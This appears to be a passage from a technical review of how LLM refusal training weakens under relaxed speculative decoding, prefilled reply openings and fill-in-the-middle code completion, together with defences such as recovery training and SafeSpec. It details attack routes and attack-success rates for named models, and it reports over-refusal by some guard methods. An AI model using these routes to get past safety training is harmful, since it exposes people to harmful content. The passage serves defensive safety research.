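| Draft alone | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Exact verification | 9% | 16% |
| Relaxed rules, average | 26% | 34% |

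Exact verification should have matched the target model alone, so the 7-point difference for Llama shows how far rounding and judging errors can move these figures. The relaxed rules are still 17 or 18 points worse than exact verification for both pairs, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by only about 3 points. Safety began to decline when the software accepted roughly 30% of draft tokens, whereas mathematics and programming performance often did not decline until about 70%.

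Attack success depended heavily on the acceptance rule. For the Qwen pair, it averaged 41% with SpecCascade but 11% with MARS, which accepts a token only if the target model ranks it first or a close second. MARS was also the slowest of the six rules on these prompts, at 1.13 times the speed of the target alone.

These losses at temperature zero don't contradict Kadadekar, who found that typical acceptance had no effect there. At that temperature the target puts all its probability on one token, so typical acceptance can accept only that token. Other rules can still accept different draft tokens. One of the six adds a constant to the acceptance probability, so it sometimes accepts a token to which the target gives zero probability. MARS compares the target's raw scores from before temperature is applied.

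Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between safety and accuracy with a bound. In terms of the harmful-reply rate $H$,

$$|H_{\text{relaxed}} - H_{\text{exact}}| \le \sum_t \text{TV}_t \cdot I_t$$

where $\text{TV}_t$ is the largest total variation distance between the relaxed and the target distribution at position $t$. $I_t$ is the most that the choice of one token there can change the chance of a harmful reply, if the target writes the rest. In the running example the first token decides everything, so $I_1 = 1$ and every later $I_t$ is 0. An allowed set with base 0.1 moves the first token's distribution by 0.8, and the harmful-reply rate indeed rises by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9.

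$I_t$ was estimated for real models by forcing different likely tokens at a position, letting the target model continue, and scoring the results. On the safety prompts, the first few tokens had most of the influence, and the relaxed distributions also differed most from the target distribution at those tokens. On mathematics and programming prompts, the influence was spread much more evenly over the reply.

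A simple repair, called SecureSD, is to verify the first $L$ tokens exactly and relax the acceptance rule afterwards. For the Qwen pair, $L = 1$ was enough to reduce average attack success to about 7%. The Llama pair needed $L = 4$, which reduced attack success from 34% to about 8% and left the speed almost unchanged. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama target, the default of $L = 1$ helped less, raising retention only from 0.57 to 0.69. SecureSD works only if the first $L$ tokens settle whether the model refuses or complies.

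The results support the prediction that safety moves towards the draft's as the check gets looser, but they don't isolate the effect of the draft's safety training, because the drafts were also far smaller and less capable than the targets. No published study appears to have varied the draft's safety training under a relaxed rule and measured refusal above temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen pair at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, but for those runs they report only the benefit of SecureSD, which recovered safety equal to 24% to 27% of the gap between the two models. Relaxed acceptance must therefore have reduced safety by at least that much under sampling too. Kadadekar's ordinary and deliberately unsafe drafts would allow a direct test.

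Systems such as EAGLE-3 use tree-based drafting, which proposes several candidate continuations at once. According to *Revisiting Lossy Verification*, the candidates at each position form a fixed list, and an allowed-set rule like SpecCascade's takes the first one in the set. In the running example with a base of 0.1, if the complying token is first in the list, the reply complies every time instead of 90% of the time. Even a perfect draft would distort the output, because a list that starts with the refusing token would raise the refusal probability from 0.9 to 1.

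With EAGLE-3 at temperature 0.7 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama target, typical acceptance scored 69.8% on MATH, compared with 76.1% for exact verification with the same truncation. On the multilingual test, the scores were 27.9% and 36.7%, respectively. Kadadekar makes no claim about EAGLE or Medusa, and there is no known test of refusal with either system.

### Using the draft to improve safety

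If a relaxed rule lets the draft's behaviour into the reply, a developer can take advantage of it by choosing a draft that is safer than the target. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, do this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that they gave recovery training. It drafts for larger models that lack this training, and the software samples from

$$p(v) + \alpha\,(q(v) - p(v))$$

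which is interpolation with $\lambda = 1 - \alpha$. A high $\alpha$ throughout would make the large model as bad at mathematics as the small one, so the method changes $\alpha$ during the reply. It tracks the match ratio, the share of recent tokens that the small model drafted and the blend accepted. While the ratio is high, $\alpha$ starts at 0.3 and the candidates are mainly tokens that both models rank highly. When it falls, which tends to happen on harmful requests, $\alpha$ rises to 0.8 and the candidates include tokens that either model ranks highly. This second step matters because the large model may rank a refusal too low for it to survive otherwise.

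Suppose the large model would comply with probability 0.9 and the small one with probability 0.01. The blend complies with probability 0.63 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 0.19 at $\alpha = 0.8$. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, under which the first blend would always comply and the second would always refuse.

The attacks started each reply with 10 to 40 tokens of harmful text. With 10 tokens, speculative decoding with a small recovery-trained model reduced attack success from 33.0% to 3.6% for Llama-2-7B and from 68.2% to 10.9% for Vicuna-7B. Giving the large models recovery training directly reduced it to 1.2% and 20.6%, respectively. SafeDecoding, an earlier method that blends in a safety-tuned copy of the large model for the first few tokens, left Llama-2-7B at 33.9%. This comparison suggests that the small model's recovery training caused the improvement, although the methods also differ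 in how long they intervene.

The main drawback was lower accuracy in mathematics. GSM8K scores fell from 15.9% to 13.7% for Llama-2-7B and from 32.3% to 26.5% for the 13-billion-parameter version. False refusals by the 7-billion-parameter model on XSTest rose by less than a point as measured by a model-based judge, and by 3.6 points as measured by a search for refusal phrases. Generation was still faster than with the large model alone, taking 11% less time per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 29% less for the 13-billion-parameter one. The small model must share the large one's vocabulary, which limits the possible pairs.

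*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the draft model unchanged and adds a safety check to verification. It builds on SpecReason, a relaxed method in which the draft model writes a whole reasoning step and the target model rates its correctness from 0 to 9. SpecReason alone had mixed effects on safety. Averaged over seven kinds of adversarial prompt, attack success for Qwen3-32B rose from 65% to 67% with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model but fell to 59% with a 4-billion-parameter one. For a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, it rose from 51% to 57%. Without the draft models' own attack success rates, we can't tell from these figures whether safety moved towards the draft model's level.

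SafeSpec works as follows:

1. The draft writes a step, and the target reads it once to rate its quality.
2. During the same reading, a small classifier attached to the target turns its internal activations at the end of the step into a safety score.
3. If the step is safe but of low quality, the target rewrites it.
4. If the step is unsafe, the software deletes it, inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary, and has the draft write 20 alternatives. It keeps the one with the highest safety score.

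The fourth step applies the arithmetic of repeated sampling to defence. If each of 20 alternatives had an independent 10% chance of being safe, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was safe.

With the 1.7-billion-parameter draft, SafeSpec cut average attack success on Qwen3-32B from 65% to 7%, while the best competing defence cut it to 22%. On the DeepSeek model, SafeSpec cut attack success from 51% to 7%. Both the reminder and the repeated sampling were necessary. Without the reminder, even 20 attempts often failed to find a safe continuation, and attack success on Qwen3-32B was 44%. With the reminder but only one attempt, it was 27%. The classifier's training data included one of the seven kinds of adversarial prompt, built from different requests, but results on most of the other six kinds were about as good.

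False refusals on XSTest rose from 1% to 10% for Qwen3-32B and from 3% to 12% for the DeepSeek model. Refusing whenever the classifier raised an alarm would have pushed these rates to 73% and 64%, because the classifier often flags harmless text. A separate guard model that checked finished replies and replaced unsafe ones with refusals was safer than SafeSpec on Qwen3-32B, with 2% attack success, but it refused 22% of the XSTest prompts.

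On ordinary reasoning problems, SafeSpec ran Qwen3-32B at 2.06 times its speed without drafting, close to SpecReason's 2.14 times. Accuracy dropped by one or two points on two mathematics tests and from 58% to 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On adversarial prompts, the safety step ran an average of 3.8 times per prompt, and generation slowed to 0.87 times the speed without drafting.

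## Replies whose opening is already written

Some interfaces let a caller write the first words of a model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers call this prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a 2025 help page, recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a format such as JSON and keeping a fictional character consistent.

Suppose the caller supplies the first $k$ tokens of $h$, a harmful answer to the prompt $x$. The model samples the rest from $\pi(\cdot \mid x, h_{\le k})$ with its usual weights and decoding rule, but it starts from a partial reply of a kind that refusal data rarely include. In the coverage formula $H = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$, this sets $q$ to 1, so the attack success rate is $b$, the harmful rate from uncovered partial replies.

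### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues use the term shallow alignment for safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. They first tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both now old, which had no safety training. The base Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the team started its replies with one of five stock refusal openings, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them do well on ordinary tests just by teaching them to start one.

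Ordinary tests can't detect this shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

and training can bring it to zero by lowering the first factor alone. If the second factor is still 1, a caller who supplies $h_1$ gets the rest of the harmful answer every time.

To find out where safety training had acted, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions of each model along harmful answers to the same 330 instructions. At each position $k$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

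$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

If the aligned model refuses at the first token with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.1, the divergence there is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\frac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. If both models would start refusing with probability 0.01 ten tokens into the harmful answer, and give every other token the same probability, the divergence at that point is zero. For both model families, the measured divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

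The aligned Llama model almost never gave a harmful reply when it wrote its own opening. It did so 42.1% of the time when given five harmful tokens to start from and 57.0% of the time when given 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase.

A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that safety depended on those tokens. Training the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and only weakly discouraged changes for later tokens, the rate after the same training was 4.6%.

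KL divergence measures how much training changed a model's predictions, but not whether it made them safer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, reports a divergence that stays high throughout the reply on safety prompts and low on general ones. This rules out the shallow pattern, but only harm rates can show whether the later changes help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe reply, which is more informative. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 under standard direct preference optimization and 9.0 when the training proceeded in stages. The staged models were also more robust to supplied openings.

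### Why the effect fades

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute shallow alignment to how models learn from example refusals. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability $p$, the update raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. For a first refusing token with probability 0.05, this factor is 0.95. Once the refusal has begun, the base model may already give the next token probability 0.95, so the factor is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the later tokens all have probability above $1-\epsilon$, their contribution to the gradient is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

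Real probabilities are less extreme. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token in an example reply rose sharply after the first few positions, but the team considers values around 0.5 high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the gradient on the token's logit is still half its maximum, so small gradients are probably not the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that the examples don't cover replies that begin harmfully. The later tokens of an example refusal follow earlier tokens of the same refusal, so even a large gradient there would teach the model to continue refusing rather than to abandon a harmful answer.

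*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another explanation, that early tokens get stronger gradients because of their position in the sequence. A result in *ShallowDefend* (2026) suggests that position alone can't be the reason. That method trains a model to assess a conversation before making a decision about it, and the divergence due to training peaks around the decision rather than at the first token. Training seems to have its strongest effect where the reply is decided, which in an ordinary refusal is at the start.

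### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal. Each of their 256 safety examples has a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, the model trains on the refusal alone. Otherwise the software draws a length $k$ between 1 and 100, puts the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer in front of the refusal, and trains the model to produce the refusal from there. The objective is

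$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The second term covers harmless instructions $x'$ paired with the model's own original answers $y'$, to keep its ordinary behaviour from changing. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model does not learn to write them.

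The refusal follows the harmful text abruptly, sometimes in the middle of a list, so developers have to construct such examples artificially. The training greatly reduced attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

On a standard test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Recovery training also helped when no one supplied an opening. In a test that varied the temperature and truncation settings, attack success on the same 330 instructions fell from 54.9% to 11.3%, which fits the coverage account of sampling.

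Like DAgger, recovery training puts the learner in a bad state and shows it the right action. But DAgger uses states that the learner reached on its own, while Qi and colleagues took their openings from a fixed set of harmful answers, which may look different from the model's own mistakes.

### Training on flawed reasoning

Reasoning models make the same problem easy to study, because a caller can supply the start of the chain of thought. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave several models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about harmful requests. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's rate of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% when it was given reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose own rate was 14.0%. Reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's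 rate from 35.9% to 63.6%, but lowered that of the safer Qwen3-4B from 95.2% to 84.4%. A supplied opening thus tends to move a model's safety rate towards that of the model that wrote it, much as draft tokens do under relaxed acceptance.

Peng and colleagues then used such openings in reinforcement learning. The model had to continue from unsafe reasoning on some harmful prompts and from overcautious reasoning on some harmless ones, and the reward depended only on its final answer. After this training, attacks that supplied unsafe reasoning succeeded 1.3% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 20.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. The model also complied with more of the harmless prompts in XSTest (91.9% against 78.0%), so it had not simply learned to refuse more.

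The model was less safe when every harmful training prompt came with an opening of flawed reasoning than when only some did, because it was never trained to start safely on its own. Training only on replies with supplied openings can therefore fail to prepare a model for ordinary use, where it writes the reply from the start.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, come closer to DAgger by collecting the model's own mistakes:

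1. The model reasons about a prompt while a separate guard model checks each token.
2. If the reasoning turns unsafe, the software cuts it off at the first unsafe token and stores what came before, including that token.
3. The model later continues from the stored text and gets a reward if its final answer is safe. On harmless prompts, it must also avoid refusing.
4. New mistakes replace the oldest ones, so the stored text stays close to what the current model would write.

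The main difference from DAgger is that the model gets a reward instead of an expert's correction. The store also keeps harmful openings from becoming too rare to learn from, because each one can be reused to start many practice runs.

The paper compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning and with Peng and colleagues' method, using the same 3,000 prompts. The attack success rates below are for adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak with no supplied opening:

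| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Openings from another model | The model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.5% | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.2% | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 19.8% | 4.9% |

Openings from another model helped the two DeepSeek models but not Qwen3-8B. Openings containing each model's own mistakes helped all three, as one would expect from imitation learning theory.

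### How recent models fare

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, placing the same misleading text either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the reply. At the end of the prompt, the text raised average attack success by 5.0 percentage points for models answering directly and by 2.8 points for models reasoning first. At the start of the reply, the increases were 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. Since the wording was identical, the difference must come from its position. The obvious explanation is that safety training covers harmful openings poorly.

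Results varied widely by model, with the largest rise, from 0.6% to 96.5%, in Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 0% on AdvBench when it reasoned first but reached 35.2% when it answered directly. Reasoning may let a model recover before it answers. On another test set with supplied openings, nine reasoning models produced unsafe reasoning 26.0% of the time but unsafe final answers 16.6% of the time.

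Li and colleagues also tested commercial models on AdvBench:

| Model | Ordinary request | With supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These models look almost equally safe on ordinary requests, so the usual refusal rate is a poor predictor of how they behave when the opening of their reply is supplied. But the low figures don't all show recovery. DeepSeek and Anthropic had documented ways to continue a partial reply. For the other models, Li and colleagues copied Anthropic's message format, and a provider may treat the partial reply as a finished earlier message rather than a reply to continue. Grok's service also had a separate safety filter that returned errors.

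The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also depends on the opening. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied parts of actual harmful answers instead of short misleading text. Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of such an answer. Several open models, including gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100% refusal to under 10% after only 25 tokens. This test counts a refusal only if a stock phrase appears within the next 50 tokens, so it misses refusals that come later or are worded differently.

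### Who can still supply an opening

Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. According to its API reference, a request ending in a partial reply returns an error on models without prefill support. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a tool for building AI agents, states that Claude 4.6 and later models lack this support, whichever cloud service runs them. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) describes structured outputs as the alternative for callers who used prefilling to get a fixed format.

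Other providers have been more permissive. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Gemini among the services that let callers write the start of a reply. Anyone who runs an open model can also write the start of its replies, whatever the developer prefers.

Removing the feature stops callers from setting $q$ to 1 but doesn't change the model's $b$. An adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can still lead the model to write a complying opening itself, and the model will then be no better at recovering than before.

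### One more pattern?

Recovery training may teach a model only to refuse after a short harmful opening, rather than give it a general tendency to stop giving harmful help. Testing the model on partial replies unlike those in training can help distinguish the two.

Lyu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. One saw only ordinary refusals. Another learned to recover from 50 harmful tokens at the start of a reply. The last learned to recover from 50 harmful tokens placed inside a refusal, at whichever of 32 random positions made the model most likely to continue harmfully. Their attack success rates were:

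| Harmful text in the test | Ordinary refusals | Recovery at the start | Recovery inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens at the start | 80.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| 100 tokens at the start | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| 50 tokens inside a refusal | 80.4% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| 100 tokens inside a refusal | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% |

Training a model to recover from harmful text at the start of a reply also helped with harmful text of other lengths and in other positions, but less. Training it to recover from harmful text inside refusals carried over almost completely to harmful text at the start, perhaps because the random positions gave it more varied practice. A model with only ordinary refusal training usually continued harmful text even after it had begun to refuse.

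Much longer openings weaken the effect of recovery training further. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that after 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time, while a recovery-trained version refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set. If that version trained on openings of at most 100 tokens, as in Qi and colleagues' recipe, its training generalized to much longer ones. But the generalization was incomplete, because a general tendency to stop should hardly depend on length and would not fail about half the time. A refusal after 500 tokens is still useful, because the caller supplied those tokens and the model withholds its own continuation.

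Which model wrote the opening seems to matter less. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with flawed reasoning from either a Qwen-based or a Llama model, then tested it with reasoning from a different Qwen-based model. Attack success was about 0.3% in both cases, compared with 19.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Subtler flaws in the reasoning are harder to recover from. In a test where the harmful intent enters gradually, *Self-ReSET* raised the share of safe replies to only 23.5% for one DeepSeek model and 37% for another, though no other method exceeded 10.5%.

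Some methods help without training on supplied openings, which counts partly against the coverage account. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that its training cut average attack success from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens, though Llama3-8B stayed above 83%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. In a simulated medical setting, attack success with supplied openings ranged from 0.4% to 16.8% across four tests, compared with 2.2% to 64.2% when reflections appeared only after pretraining. Both methods may teach the model to recognise harm more broadly, so that an unfamiliar partial reply matters less.

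Models already seem to detect harm partway through a reply, even when they don't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* paused generation and inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. This often produced a refusal, even though the harmful text was still in the context. After 500 harmful tokens, the insertion raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% and Gemma-2-9B's to between 79% and 94%, without further training. A simple classifier using the models' activations at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy.

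Refusal training had therefore tied refusing to the start of a turn, and repeating that cue partway through a reply brought the refusal back. If the model already detects the harm, recovery training only has to teach it to refuse at other points in the reply, which may be why just 256 examples have such a large effect.

Further fine-tuning can also easily undo the benefit of recovery training. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate when given 100-token openings fell from 90% to 10%. A developer who fine-tunes such a model would have to retest it with supplied openings, because a test that lets the model write its own opening could miss the loss.

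## Fill-in-the-middle code completion

A caller who supplies the opening of a reply controls the text before the model's output, and a code editor also controls the text after it. Programmers mostly work in the middle of a file, so a useful suggestion has to fit the code on both sides of the cursor. An ordinary left-to-right model can't use the code below the cursor, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

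### How a left-to-right model learns to infill

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this by rearranging the training text, without changing the model's architecture. Their software cuts a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix. It moves the middle to the end and puts a special marker token in front of each piece. The model then trains as usual on the rearranged text. By the time it reaches the middle, it has already read the code on both sides. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Infilling Code Generation*, write the probability that the model learns as

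$$P(\text{prefix})\;P(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix})\;P(\text{middle} \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix})$$

Here is a function from Bavarian and colleagues' test set, with its description shortened:

```
def unique(l: list):
    """Return sorted unique elements in a list"""
    return sorted(list(set(l)))
```

Suppose the missing middle is `list(set(l))`. The prefix is the code through `sorted(`, and the suffix is the last bracket. The editor sends the prefix and the suffix, each after its marker, and then the marker for the middle. The model writes `list(set(l))` and an end-of-text token, which signals that the new code connects to the suffix. A model that saw only the prefix would probably write the closing bracket too, leaving the file with one too many.

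Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without this rearrangement. Rearranging half of the documents did not make the models worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction. Fine-tuning a pretrained model to infill took a lot of extra computation to reach a similar level. Developers therefore have good reason to teach infilling during pretraining, before safety fine-tuning begins.

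### Why refusal may not carry over

Safety fine-tuning uses a chat template, which wraps each message in tokens that mark whose turn it is, and the model learns to refuse at the start of its own turn. An infilling request has no turns, so it lacks this cue. As with supplied openings, $q$ in the coverage formula is 1.

The suffix makes refusing harder still. If the model's predictions are consistent with each other, Bayes' rule gives

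$$P(\text{middle} \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix}) \;\propto\; P(\text{middle} \mid \text{prefix})\;P(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, \text{middle})$$

Suppose safety training carried over to code, so that the model would refuse with probability 0.9 if it saw only the prefix, and suppose the suffix is 1,000 times as probable after working code as after a written refusal. When the model sees the suffix too, the probability of refusing falls to $0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 \times 1000)$, or about 0.9%. The factor of 1,000 is invented, but written refusals almost never appear between two halves of a working program, so the real factor could be larger. A model could also decline by leaving the gap empty, which would often fit the suffix better, but ordinary refusal data doesn't teach that.

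Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Completion to Editing* that completion tools typically use base models, which have had no safety training, because instruction-tuned models require a chat template that conflicts with the infilling markers. This is a limitation of the interface, and anyone who runs an open instruction-tuned model can leave out the template and send the markers directly.

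A tool can also ask a chat model in plain words to fill the gap, but the results are often poor. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that most errors came from bad formatting or repeated code rather than faulty logic. They let the model repeat some of the surrounding code and then deleted the overlap. On 1,640 gaps in short programs, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 7.4% to 49%.

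### The safety comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared base models that infilled using markers with instruction-tuned models from the same families. The instruction-tuned models replied in a search-and-replace format, in which the model quotes a piece of the file and then writes a new version of it. The attack success rates on two levels of a test were:

| Model and format | Level 1 | Level 2 |
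|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder base, infilling | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder instruction-tuned, search-and-replace | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 base, infilling | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 instruction-tuned, search-and-replace | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, as tested in 2024 | 98.8% | 99.4% |

*Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests these tools with 80 harmful requests presented in code. The requests cover illegal activity, hate speech, pornography and other harmful content, so most are the kind a chatbot would normally refuse, rather than requests for malicious software. The second level of the test uses more complex code than the first.

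The Copilot row appears to contain an error. Cheng and colleagues report success rates of 99.4% on level 1 and 41.3% on level 2 for code in Python, and 98.8% and 50.6% for code in Go. Zhang and colleagues' two figures match the level 1 results for Go and Python, so the row seems to list two level 1 results as if they came from different levels.

Copilot's lower rate on level 2 doesn't necessarily show better safety. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble following the more complex code. Amazon Q, another completion tool, had rates of 46.3% and 22.3% in Python. It often stopped partway through a suggestion on pornographic requests, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that it was detecting harmful content.

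### Separating the model from the format

The large drop between the base and instruction-tuned models has two possible causes, because Zhang and colleagues changed the model and the format together. Instruction tuning may have made the model safer in every format. Or it may have taught refusal only in chat, in which case the instruction-tuned model would be nearly as unsafe as the base model when it infills. Testing both models in both formats would show which is right. For Qwen2.5-Coder on level 1, two of the four results are missing:

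| | Infilling with markers | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100.0% | Not tested |
| Instruction-tuned model | Not tested | 13.8% |

Let $A$ be the missing rate for the instruction-tuned model with markers. The total drop of 86.2 points consists of $100.0 - A$ points from changing the model and $A - 13.8$ points from then changing the format. If $A$ were 95%, the format would account for 81.2 points, and safety training would hardly have carried over to infilling. If $A$ were 20%, the format would account for only 6.2 points.

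The coverage account predicts a high value of $A$. It also predicts that the base model would do badly in both formats, since returning to a chat format can't restore refusals the model never learned. If the base model were much safer in search-and-replace form, something else about the format would have to be responsible. For instance, the format might be too hard for a base model to follow.

A fair experiment would use the same requests, sampling settings and judge for every combination of model and format. It would also test each combination on harmless code, because the instruction-tuned model may look safe only because it has lost its infilling skill. A useful third format would be a plain-language request to the instruction-tuned model to fill the gap, which keeps the chat template but not the search-and-replace structure. Zhang and colleagues used such requests to measure completion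 quality, but not safety.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. The appendix to Zhang et al. reports completion scores for many more models, but no safety test of an instruction-tuned model with infilling markers. Several other studies vary either the model or the kind of task.

*Code Llama* (2023), the report on a family of open coding models, compares base and instruction-tuned models on the same toxicity benchmark. The base 7-billion-parameter model produced toxic text 22.64% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 0.04% of the time. Instruction tuning can therefore have a very large effect when the test stays the same, though this test involved no infilling. The family would suit the missing infilling experiment because its developers taught infilling in pretraining and released both base and instruction-tuned versions.

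*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 instruction-tuned models on two kinds of request for malicious code. One described the code to write, and the other gave a malicious program with a piece missing for the model to fill in. The models refused 40.36% of the description requests but only 15.36% of the completion requests. For GPT-4, the rates were 53.9% and 13%.

This comes closest to testing one aligned model in two formats, but every open model used its normal chat format, with a placeholder for the gap instead of infilling markers. The two tasks also used different requests. The models refused 60.80% of descriptions that contained openly malicious terms and 28.43% of those that described the same sort of function neutrally. Eight of the 11 models refused completions less often than even the neutral descriptions, but the other three refused completions more often. Llama-3-8B,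 for example, refused 35% of completions and 28.43% of neutral descriptions.

The completion tasks also required less help from the model. The missing piece averaged about four lines in most of the completion prompts, and the judge counted any completion as harmful, even if the added lines were harmless by themselves. A model might reasonably treat those lines as less serious than a whole malicious program. The result therefore suggests that refusal is weaker in completion tasks, but it doesn't show how much weaker.

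Models can be less likely to refuse when asked for code, even without a gap to fill. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets, describes an unpublished benchmark of 13 coding models. Each model refused requests for harmful code 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often than matching requests for harmful information in prose. If an experiment gave code requests to the infilling model and prose requests to the chat model, this difference would look like an effect of the markers.

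Newer chat models seem less sensitive to a simple change of task. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested two Claude and two Gemini models through Copilot's chat interface between April and June 2026. The models gave harmful answers to 8 of 816 direct requests, and to 8 of 816 requests written as a single code fix. But both versions went through the chat interface, where the models had learned to refuse, so we can't infer from this result what the same models would do with infilling markers.

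### Returning completion to a chat format

Search-and-replace infilling avoids the need for markers by turning a gap into an editing task. It works as follows:

1. The software puts a comment in the file to mark the gap and sends the file to a chat model as an ordinary message.
2. The model copies out the comment and some of the code around it. This is the search block.
3. The model writes a replace block, which contains the same code with the gap filled in.
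4. The software finds the first block in the file and replaces it with the second.

With search-and-replace, the model replies at the start of its own turn, where it learned to refuse, and it can decline in words without putting a refusal into the program. It can also correct mistakes near the gap, which a model that only fills the gap cannot do. To test this, Zhang and colleagues deliberately damaged the code around gaps. DeepSeek-V3's base model restored none of the gaps exactly when infilling, while its chat model restored 24.5% with search-and-replace.

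The format also recovers much of the completion skill that chat models seem to lose. On CrossCodeEval, a test that requires information from several files, the models reproduced the missing code exactly in the following shares of cases:

| Model family | Base model, infilling | Chat model, asked in words | Chat model, search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.1% | 23.4% | 44.4% |
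| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.9% | 39.0% | 56.1% |

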